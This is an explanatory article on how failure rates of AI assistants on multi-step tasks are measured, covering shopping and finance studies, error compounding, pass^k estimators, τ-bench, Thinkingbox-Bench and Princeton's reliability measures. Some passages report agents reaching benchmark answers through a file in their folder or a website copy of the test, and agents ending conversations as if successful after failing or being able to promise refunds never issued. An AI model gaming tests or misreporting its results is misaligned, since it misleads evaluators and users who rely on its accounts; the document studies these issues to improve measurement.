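# How often AI chatbots fail at multi-step tasks, and how failure is measured in deployed assistants

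## What a task failure rate measures

An AI assistant's failure rate is the number of tasks it fails divided by the number people give it, under stated definitions of "task" and "failure". People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do multi-step tasks, like changing a booking, debugging a program or working out whether a symptom needs a doctor. Academic researchers, AI companies, consumer groups and vendors all publish failure rates for such tasks. These rates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from what each publisher counts.

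Within two weeks in September 2026, the press reported that chatbots got 57% of financial questions and 86% of shopping questions wrong. Both figures come from tests with thousands of answers, but only the financial figure is an error rate, and it depends on a very strict marking rule.

### The shopping and finance studies

The shopping figure comes from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen. It asked each version every question five times and collected 8,794 answers, about forty per question. It found a repeatable conflict on 86% of the questions, where a conflict means contradictory details that a person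 could easily check. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, wrote that the assistants "are wrong 86% of the time", but also quoted Product.ai's narrower wording about contradictory prices, outdated products and disputed specifications.

A question can have a repeatable conflict even when most of its answers are right. If seven of its eight versions get the right price every time and the eighth gets last month's price every time, 35 of the 40 answers are right. But a search for contradictions would miss the error if all eight versions got the same wrong price.

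Of the 913 price answers that Product.ai could check against current listings, 15% were wrong, by a median of $300. It also reported a rate of "costly errors", which ranged from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. The same set of answers therefore produced figures of 86%, 15%, and 14% to 56%, depending on how failure was defined.

Assistants can disagree on a price without any of them being wrong. *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (The News International, 2026) describes a test by BeSeenByAI, a company that sells services for making websites visible to AI systems. The company asked three assistants for the prices of 136 brands whose websites displayed none, and its researchers checked by hand all 38 cases in which the answers seemed to differ. Sixteen were plain errors. In ten of these an assistant gave a wrong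 number for the right company, and in six it priced a different business of the same name. Of the rest, seventeen compared different plans or billing periods, four were effectively the same figure, and one was the researchers' own mistake. This was a single run by a vendor with an interest in the result, and the proportion may not carry over to products such as laptops and mattresses.

The finance figure better supports its headline. It comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings, five times each, and marked more than 10,000 answers. According to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, an answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. On average,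 43% of answers passed, excluding one model that its developer had since retired.

Under that rule, an answer can fail without containing anything false. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of the failures, and other kinds of incompleteness made up 37.1%. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, so reading the 57% failure rate as the rate of invented rules overstates it by a factor of about sixteen. Begeek's *Conseils financiers* (2026) gives an example of an invented rule, in which a model claimed that a graduate could suspend student-loan repayments by moving abroad, when the move could raise them. Saturn's standard is still defensible, because a missing deadline can cost someone as much as a false rule.

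A failure rate depends as much on the mix of questions as on the marking. Models failed 46% of the time on Saturn's easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 88% of the time on the hard ones, which combined several tax rules with exact sums. Some models failed 99% of the hard set, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Saturn could have got almost any average between 46% and 88% for the same models by changing the proportions of easy and hard questions.

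The British consumer organisation Which? used points to mark answers on a similar subject. Its researchers asked five free AI tools 15 common money questions and gave each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, including accuracy and clarity. An answer that omits one warning loses a few points under this system, whereas Saturn would fail it. Overall scores ran from 60% to 68%, but these are average marks and can't be converted into pass rates.

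### Tasks, benchmarks and end-to-end success

All of these exercises asked a chatbot questions and graded its answers, but nobody acted on them. Other jobs require an action. For example, a traveller might ask an airline's chat assistant to move a flight from Tuesday to Thursday and refund the fare difference, since the Thursday flight is cheaper.

The airline's chat assistant is a *deployed assistant*, meaning an AI chatbot or agent that real users can use now. The term covers the assistant's interface, tools and settings as well as the underlying model. If the airline hasn't given the assistant access to its refund system, the assistant will fail at this traveller's task however good its model is.

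The request is a *multi-step task*, one that succeeds only if several dependent actions or exchanges are all correct. The assistant has to complete ten steps, most of which depend on earlier ones: identify the traveller, find the booking, read the fare rules, search Thursday's flights, quote a price, get the traveller's agreement, cancel the old seat, book the new one, work out the difference and send it to the right card.

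*Benchmark accuracy* is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model gets right under the test's conditions. The airline might write 200 questions about its fare rules, each with all the necessary details, and find that the model answers 190 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. *End-to-end success* means that the user reached the goal by the end. In this case, the traveller must have a seat on Thursday and have received the refund. The task still counts as a success if the assistant misread the date at first and then corrected itself. If the assistant explained every rule correctly but never issued the refund, the task failed, despite the model's 95% accuracy on the benchmark.

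### What to divide by

A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of customers, tasks, conversations or replies. In an invented example, 100 customers bring 120 tasks to an airline's assistant. Some customers give up and come back later, so the tasks take 150 conversations and 900 replies.

| Unit | What counts as a failure | Failures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | The reply contains an error | 63 | 900 | 7% |
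| Conversation | It ends with the task unfinished | 54 | 150 | 36% |
| Task | No conversation ever finishes it | 24 | 120 | 20% |
| User | At least one of the person's tasks is never finished | 22 | 100 | 22% |

All four rates describe the same events. An engineer looking for faulty replies would want the first. The conversation rate is higher than the task rate because 30 of the unfinished conversations belong to tasks that the customer completed on another try. The rate per user depends on how long users are observed. If each task has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, a person who brings five tasks has a 67% chance of seeing at least one fail.

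### How errors compound

The gap between 7% of replies and 20% of tasks is typical, because a long task offers many chances to slip. If each of the ten steps in the flight change goes right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and steps fail independently, a 95% success rate per step gives a task success rate of about 60% (0.95^10). At 99% per step, it is about 90% (0.99^10). The four-point improvement per step looks small on a benchmark, but it cuts task failures from about 40% to 10%.

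This arithmetic assumes that every mistake makes the task fail, but many can be corrected. The assistant may notice that it has searched the wrong date, or the traveller may point it out. If half of the mistakes are corrected, the chance that a step ends well rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance that all ten do is 0.975^10, or about 78%. The failure rate falls from 40% to 22% even though the model makes mistakes just as often, so a per-step error rate alone cannot predict end-to-end success.

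The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. This is rarely true. Some bookings are difficult at every step. A misreading at the second step also tends to persist, because the assistant keeps working from its own earlier text. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) write in *Beyond pass@1* that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", where an agent is a model that acts through software tools.

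Correlation between errors does not by itself lower the success rate. Suppose half the bookings are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are awkward, with 91%. The average per step is still 95%, but about 65% of bookings succeed, slightly more than the 60% from the simple formula, because errors cluster in tasks that would have failed anyway. Correlation does lower the success rate when it makes errors harder to recover from, since an assistant that has misunderstood the booking will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work. If steps get harder as the task goes on, a 95% rate measured on isolated steps is also too high.

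Khanal, Tao and Zhou ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 attempts, and gave partial credit for each subtask completed. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for jobs that would take a person five minutes or less to 0.44 for jobs of two hours or more. On document processing, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. No single error rate per step fits both results. Partial credit can overstate success, since an assistant that handles a refund request but never sends the refund could still get most of the credit. The researchers also found that repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, which is one reason to measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, directly.

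### Deciding whether a task succeeded

So far the examples have assumed that somebody knows which tasks failed. There are three common ways to find out.

One way to tell whether an assistant failed at a task is to check the result. For example, an airline can look in its database for a Thursday seat in the traveller's name and a refund of the right amount. Khanal and colleagues used this kind of check wherever they could, running a program over the files the agent left behind, so that the same result always got the same score. But such a check covers only what its designer thought to include. If the assistant booked the Thursday flight without waiting for the traveller to agree, the database would still show the right seat and refund.

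Another way to measure failure is to have a person or a language model read the conversation and label it a success or a failure. This works for advice, where there is no database to inspect, and language models can judge thousands of conversations cheaply, though they make errors. But both kinds of judge see only the text. If the assistant writes that a refund is on its way, the judge has little reason to doubt it, even if no refund was issued.

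The remaining way to tell whether a task failed is to ask the user, who knows the goal best. But users may answer before they know the outcome. For example, a traveller may give the chat five stars on Monday and find on Friday that the refund never came.

The researcher Alan Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, suggests watching what people do next instead of asking them. Ai linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large online retailers. Among shoppers who had not visited the store in the past week, visits to the product that the assistant named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. Ai proposes evaluating shopping assistants by the share of answers followed by such a visit. This share measures influence more than success, because a shopper who follows a bad recommendation counts the same as one who follows a good one, and shoppers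 who don't visit the product may still have got what they wanted from the chat.

### Sampling error and biased samples

Most failure rates come from a sample, because hardly anyone can check every task. Suppose the airline picks 400 tasks at random and finds that 80 failed, a rate of 20%. Another 400 would have given a slightly different rate. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 400, or 2 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either side of the observed rate gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 24%. If the airline repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many tasks.

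The n in the formula has to count independent cases. Saturn marked more than 10,000 answers to 121 questions, and repeating a question gives no information about the questions Saturn left out. Even if the 121 were a random sample of everything people ask about money, the interval around 57% could extend as far as nine points on either side. Google raised a similar objection to the Which? test, saying that 15 queries were not a representative sample.

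A larger sample is not necessarily more representative. Suppose the airline counts only the tasks that customers write in about. Out of every 100 tasks, 20 fail, and half of those customers write in, which makes 10 messages. Of the 80 customers whose tasks succeeded, one in ten writes in, which makes 8. The failure rate among these messages is 10 in 18, or 56%. With 40,000 messages, the 95% interval would be only half a percentage point either side of 56%, even though the assistant fails 20% of the time.

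## Repeating the same business task: τ-bench and Thinkingbox-Bench

A laboratory test avoids this kind of bias because the tester picks the tasks in advance and records every result. The tester can also restore every record to its starting state and run the same task again, which an airline can't do with a real customer. The best-known such test for customer service is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in June 2024. Its original tasks cover an airline and a shop.

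### One τ-bench task

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task about a delayed flight. A simulated user, meaning a language model instructed to play the customer, contacts the airline. Its instructions specify that the traveller doesn't want to change or cancel the flight, but the agent can't see this at the start. The agent has tools for looking up customers, changing bookings and sending travel certificates as compensation. It also has the airline's written policy, which allows a certificate for a delay only after the traveller has changed or cancelled the booking.

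The agent should therefore look up the traveller's details and issue nothing. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the state a correct solution would leave. In this task, the database should be unchanged from the start.

An agent fails if it explains the policy perfectly but sends a $150 certificate anyway, because the certificate is in the database. The comparison isn't affected by the order in which the agent looks things up, but it also leaves out most of the conversation, so an agent could promise the traveller a certificate, never issue one, and pass.

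An agent can even pass some tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that never changes the database passes those without reading the policy.

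Because only the final database is graded, actions that change it matter far more than look-ups. Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' attempts with correct solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each surplus or missing action that changes the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each surplus or missing look-up cut them by 19%. This difference is partly built into the scoring, since a surplus booking spoils the final database and a surplus search doesn't. In Qwen3-Thinking's attempts, only about one step in six changed the database, so an agent could get 95% of its steps right and still make most of its mistakes on the steps that change the database.

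### Scoring repeated attempts

Testers who run each task several times can summarise the results in three ways:

- *pass@1* is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds.
- *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds.
- *pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a particular refund, and each attempt is independent. Its pass@1 is 80%. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.2^8, or more than 99.99%. Its pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is 0.8^8, or about 17%. A programmer who can test an agent's code and discard the bad versions might care about pass@k. An airline that receives the same refund request from eight customers cares about pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt.

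In practice nobody knows that the chance is exactly 80%. A tester sees c successes in n attempts and has to estimate pass^k from those. τ-bench introduced this estimator for a single task:

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(c,k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all succeeded. Their ratio, C(c,k) / C(n,k), is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no failure. The benchmark's overall score is the average of this ratio over all tasks. The estimator for pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k), which subtracts from 1 the share of groups that contain no success.

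Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. If the agent's true chance of success is 80%, as it may well be, its pass^8 is 17%, and this estimate is far too low. But the formula is *unbiased*, meaning its estimates would average out to the true value if the tester repeated the whole set of ten attempts many times. For an agent whose true chance is 80%, the possible results are as follows.

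| Successes in 10 attempts | Chance of this result | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average 16.8%, which is 0.8^8. But any single set of ten attempts gives an estimate of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so the estimate is close to useless for a single task. Averaging over 500 such tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 points, which is why pass^k makes sense as a score for a whole benchmark.

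### How Thinkingbox-Bench works

Thinkingbox-Bench, built by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, may be the largest published use of these measures on business tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model. The tasks come from five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a digital bank and a consulting firm. Typical requests include changing a hotel booking, extending an insurance payment deadline and giving an employee access to an application.

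The researchers started from a confidential collection of real support cases. They kept the structure of the cases, such as which approval a request needs and which records have to agree, and replaced every name, ticket and database row with invented ones. Then they wrote the correct final database for each task, ran agents on the tasks, and removed any with broken tools, ambiguous goals, conflicting rules or more than one defensible outcome. A correct solution takes between four and nine actions on average, depending on the organisation, and the agent has to follow a policy of roughly 950 to 3,700 words.

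OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini plays the user in every conversation. The opening request is fixed and often incomplete. In one task, a shopper wants to upgrade a membership and will give a name and email address only if the agent asks. The simulated user has to stick to the facts in its instructions, can't use tools, and sends at most ten further messages. Its wording varies, so the agent faces a slightly different conversation in each of the twenty attempts.

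At the end, a program compares the whole database with the correct one. A missing refund fails the task, and so does a duplicate support ticket that no customer would notice. In 30 of the 507 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also judges the agent's final message, for example to check that it doesn't reveal a hotel's confidential classification. The final message doesn't count in the other 477 tasks, so the scores mostly measure whether the records are right, not whether the agent described them truthfully.

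### Results

The table gives results for the six models with the highest averages, plus Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times | Published pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 25.4% |
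| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |

The last two columns differ because Li and colleagues didn't use τ-bench's estimator for their pass^20 scores. With 20 attempts and k = 20, that estimator is the share of tasks that the model solved every time. The researchers wanted a measure that could still separate weak models on hard tasks, so they raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and averaged the results. A task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 then counts as 0.95^20, or 36% of a success, while τ-bench's estimator would count it as zero. They acknowledge that this method is biased, and the bias is upward. Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has a published pass^20 of 17.60%, but it solved 13.4% of the tasks (68 of 507) every time.

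Models solved far more tasks at least once than they solved every time. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model. Claude Opus 5 solved far fewer at least once, but it solved 241 tasks (47.53%) every time, more than any other model.

The averages also hide differences between types of work. Opus 5 succeeded in 80.7% of attempts at the online shop and 50.0% at the hotel group. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82.2% of attempts at the shop, slightly more than Opus 5, but only 41.4% at the bank's support desk.

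### Why an average cannot be raised to a power

GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with a published score of 46.89%. If Astra had the same 58.31% chance of solving each task, its pass^20 would have been 0.5831^20, or about 0.002%. Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks every time, compared with an expected count of less than one at that rate.

The calculation fails because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass^20 of 50%. A model with a 50% chance on every task has the same pass@1, but its pass^20 is about one in a million. The correct calculation raises each task's success rate to the 20th power and then averages the results.

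Astra's results are close to the all-or-nothing case. It solved 231 tasks in all twenty attempts and 147 in none, so three-quarters of the tasks had the same result every time. On the remaining 129, it succeeded about half the time. Kimi-K3's average was only a point lower, but it always solved just 68 tasks and never solved 31. On the other 408, it succeeded about 55% of the time.

This matters a lot to someone who always brings the same kind of task. If 100 employees each repeatedly made one routine request, drawn at random from this benchmark, Astra would succeed every time for about 46 of them, never succeed for 29, and give mixed results for 25. Kimi-K3 would always succeed for about 13, never succeed for 6, and give mixed results for 81. The failure rate across all attempts would be about 42% with either assistant, but very few of Astra's users would experience a rate close to that,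 and they would give contradictory answers if asked how well it works.

Astra's pattern is probably easier for a company to manage, because the company can find out which requests fail and send them to a person. Kimi-K3's failures are harder to predict. However, twenty successes in a row don't prove that a task is safe, since a task with a 14% chance of failure on each attempt would still pass all twenty about one time in twenty. Real requests of "the same kind" also differ in their details, so an employee's results would vary more than the results of one task repeated exactly.

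Kimi-K3's figures for solving a task at least once may overstate how much trying again would help its users, because the benchmark restores the database before every attempt and a real company can't. If the assistant cancels the wrong booking on the first try, the second try starts with that booking cancelled.

The user also has to know that the first try failed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and then ended the conversation normally, without an open question. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found wrong values in 78% of the failures and unintended extra changes in 43%. Someone judging success from the agent's closing message would have missed many of these failures.

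In one failed attempt, a customer support lead at the bank asked to upgrade read-only access to an administration tool. The agent checked the employee's role and existing access, then tried to grant the new access directly. The system returned an error because the employee already had access to the tool. The policy required the agent to handle the upgrade as a new access request, but the agent never recovered from the error. Li and colleagues classified about 80% of failures as failures to recover from a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search. That share is somewhat inflated, because their sorting rules looked for such errors first and gave each failure only one label.

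### Faulty answer keys

All of these scores are reliable only if the answer key has the correct final database for each task. In the delayed-flight task described above, τ-bench's original key was wrong. It included the $150 certificate, which the airline's policy didn't allow, so an agent had to break the policy to pass.

Cuadron and colleagues found this error when they audited the benchmark for Amazon. They also found a shop task whose answer key required exchanging an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different version of the product. Other tasks left out necessary information. In one, the instruction was to pay with "the credit card", but the customer had several on file. The audit led to a corrected set of tasks, τ-Bench Verified.

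Researchers at Princeton University went further and kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Their leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists reasons for excluding the rest, including wrong passenger details, answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, and requests for dates already in the past. The best agent scored 83.1% on the remaining tasks. A score from 26 tasks has a standard error of about seven points, so it is less precise than a score from all 50.

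Problems can also arise outside the answer key. In December 2025, the Princeton researchers removed a group of results from another leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because one type of agent's instructions contained examples from the test.

A wrong key distorts pass^k especially badly because it makes a competent agent fail every attempt, as if it couldn't do the task. Wrong keys don't seem to explain most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved, though. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, but that is unlikely to have happened in 116 tasks that the researchers had inspected one by one. Astra more probably misreads certain rules the same way each time.

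### Simulated users

Simulated users may make the tasks too easy. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that the user in Thinkingbox-Bench is always cooperative, never misremembers a date and never changes its mind. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) at the payments company PayPal gave simulated customers different personalities, such as confrontational or easily distracted. On one customer-support task, the agent's pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulated conversations across five tasks, so the size of that gap means little, but it does show that a test with a single type of customer can miss failures.

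Simulated users may also make the tasks unfairly hard by inventing details. If the user makes up an order number, a good agent may change the wrong order. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the simulated user's messages for claims that neither its instructions nor the conversation supported. The models flagged 6.3% of the messages, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they looked at, so the true rate may be nearer 3%.

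The flags were unevenly spread across models, covering 1.7% of the simulated user's messages to Claude Opus 5, 10.4% of those to GPT-5.4 and 23.9% of those to the older GPT-5.2. Perhaps some agents ask more often for details that the user doesn't have. Whatever the cause, part of the gap between two models could come from the simulated user, so a lead as small as Opus 5's one point over GPT-5.4 on pass@1 is weak evidence that Opus 5 is better.

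### Narrow domains

A high score on customer-service tasks may also reflect training on similar tasks. In *WRIT*, Gu, Han and Zhou (2026) trained a small model, with four billion parameters, on 2,000 artificial service conversations. The trained model outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 running without extended reasoning on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Li and colleagues had a similar result on their own benchmark. After they trained Qwen3.8-27B on fewer than 200 separate tasks in the same environment, its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, above both Astra and Kimi-K3.

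These gains are real and useful to a company that wants an assistant for refunds, but they make it risky to treat the scores as a measure of general reliability. Li and colleagues don't claim that their 507 tasks are a representative sample of business work, so Opus 5's 33.5% failure rate on the benchmark is not an estimate of how often it fails in offices.

### Successors to τ-bench and current scores

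In the original τ-bench, only the agent can act, and the customer only answers questions. This leaves out much of technical support, where the customer has to restart a router or change a setting on a phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) adds a telecoms domain in which the simulated user also has tools. It ties the user's behaviour to those tools and to what the user can observe, which limits what the user can invent. Agents did markedly worse when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they controlled everything themselves.

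The current version is τ³-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecoms and banking. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark and also sells customer-service agents, wrote in its announcement, *τ³-Bench*, that it had corrected many of the older tasks, drawing on Amazon's audit and on fixes from Anthropic and others.

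Sierra also added a test of spoken conversations, with accents, background noise, interruptions and poor phone lines. Text agents without extended reasoning completed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't confirm who the caller was, which made the later steps impossible.

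The new banking tasks address the complaint that older tests gave the agent everything it needed. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and sometimes it can learn that a tool exists only by reading one of them. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At launch the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. That rose only to about 40% when Sierra supplied exactly the right documents, so applying the rules was harder than finding them.

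Scores have roughly doubled since then. At the start of December 2026, the top three models on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, were Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). These gaps are too small to rank the models with any confidence, and part of the rise may come from differences between the two companies' test set-ups.

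## Princeton's reliability measures for AI agents

A pass^k score records only whether an agent succeeded every time. Users may also want to know whether the agent can handle a broken tool or an oddly worded request, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve measures for such questions, developed by the Princeton group that cut τ-bench's airline tasks to 26. The paper first appeared in February, and its final version added newer models.

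In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reliability is a separate property from accuracy, because two agents with the same average accuracy can fail in very different ways, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox-Bench. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. But the most accurate agent in their study scores 80%, and they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering.

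### What the researchers tested

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which have short factual answers but require browsing the web, reading files or running code. The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions, then again with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Where a model allowed it, they set its temperature to zero, which stops it from choosing words at random. Agents in products may therefore vary more than these did.

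Before the final version of the paper, the researchers found that agents could sometimes access the answers to the GAIA benchmark. A file in the agent's folder contained the answer, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. The researchers blocked access to both and posted new results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

### Consistency of outcome, path and cost

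An agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if four runs succeed, and 0.04 if three do. In the February version, an error in the variance calculation gave every task with mixed results a zero, so the 30% to 75% range in *New Paper* is out of date. The tracker's current scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

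High consistency does not always mean an agent is reliable, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Measuring consistency over only five runs also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes split four to one or all have the same result.

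Two further measures compare the paths an agent takes in different runs. One compares the mix of actions, such as the share of searches and bookings, and the other compares their order. Each score is 1 minus the average distance between all pairs of runs. For the mix, the distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two runs use the same actions in the same proportions. For the order, it is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For example, if one run looks up the customer, searches flights and books, and another searches flights, looks up the customer and books, the mix is identical and scores 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

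On the tracker, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues infer that agents choose similar actions each time but take them in different orders. Part of this gap comes from how the scores are calculated. Two runs with different mixes of actions must also differ as sequences, so the order score can never be higher than the mix score.

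To score how consistently an agent uses resources such as money and time, the researchers divide each resource's standard deviation by its mean, average these ratios, and raise e to the negative of that average. The tracker's scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to average ratios of about 40% to 20%.

Taking the same path every time isn't always desirable. A programming agent can add a check to a login form by editing the web page first or the server first, and a user who gets working code may not care which. An agent that can switch routes may also be better at getting past obstacles. Someone who wants ideas for a story wouldn't want the same ones every time. An auditor who has to review each step, however, would prefer a fixed path. The researchers suggest leaving out the path measures where variety is useful.

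### Robustness to faults, formats and rewording

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The researchers altered three things:

- **Tools.** Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Data formats.** A field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM.
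- **Instructions.** OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of someone typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, fragments and typos.

The median agent on the tracker scores 1.00 for faults, 0.96 for formats and 0.87 for rewording. Rewording scores range from 0.76 to 0.96, so every agent lost some accuracy when the same request was reworded.

Rabanser and colleagues found the largest losses on GAIA, where a reworded question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step then builds on the first misreading. An airline request allows only a few valid actions, however the customer phrases it.

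The fault test was also milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten reaches the agent, so it would see an error on roughly 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, it would see no errors about four times in five. The faults are random glitches, whereas an agent on Thinkingbox-Bench often had to work out why the system had refused a request and do something else.

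Another weakness is that some of the rewordings change the task. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. A published rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, which does two of the agent's steps for it. Other rewordings may drop a detail the agent needs, and part of the measured loss would then come from GPT-4o's rewording.

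### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They used the answers to measure two skills.

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. The researchers group attempts by confidence and, for each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of attempts that succeeded. They average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

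An agent can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks, succeeds on 70 and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration score is 1, but its discrimination is 0.5. Agent B also succeeds on 70 of the 100 tasks. It reports 90% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on 54 of them, then reports 40% confidence on the other 40 and succeeds on 16. Its calibration score is also 1, and its discrimination is 0.79.

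Suppose the user has time to check 40 results. With agent A, the user can only pick at random and will find about 12 of the 30 failures. With agent B, the user checks the 40 low-confidence results and finds 24. Among the 60 unchecked results, about 18 are failures with agent A and 6 with agent B.

Poor calibration is easier to work around. If agent B reported 99% instead of 90%, and 95% instead of 40%, its confidence would be far too high, but the user could still find the same 24 failures by checking the 40 tasks with the lowest confidence. A fixed rule such as "check everything below 80%" would find none of them.

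Calibration has improved in recent models, and the tracker's scores now range from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent ties for the lowest. Using that agent's confidence to choose which results to check would be barely better than choosing at random.

Newer models generally discriminate better on the airline tasks, but on GAIA, discrimination has hardly improved, and it worsened in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's reactions may give the agent a clue about whether it succeeded, while a web search gives no such clue.

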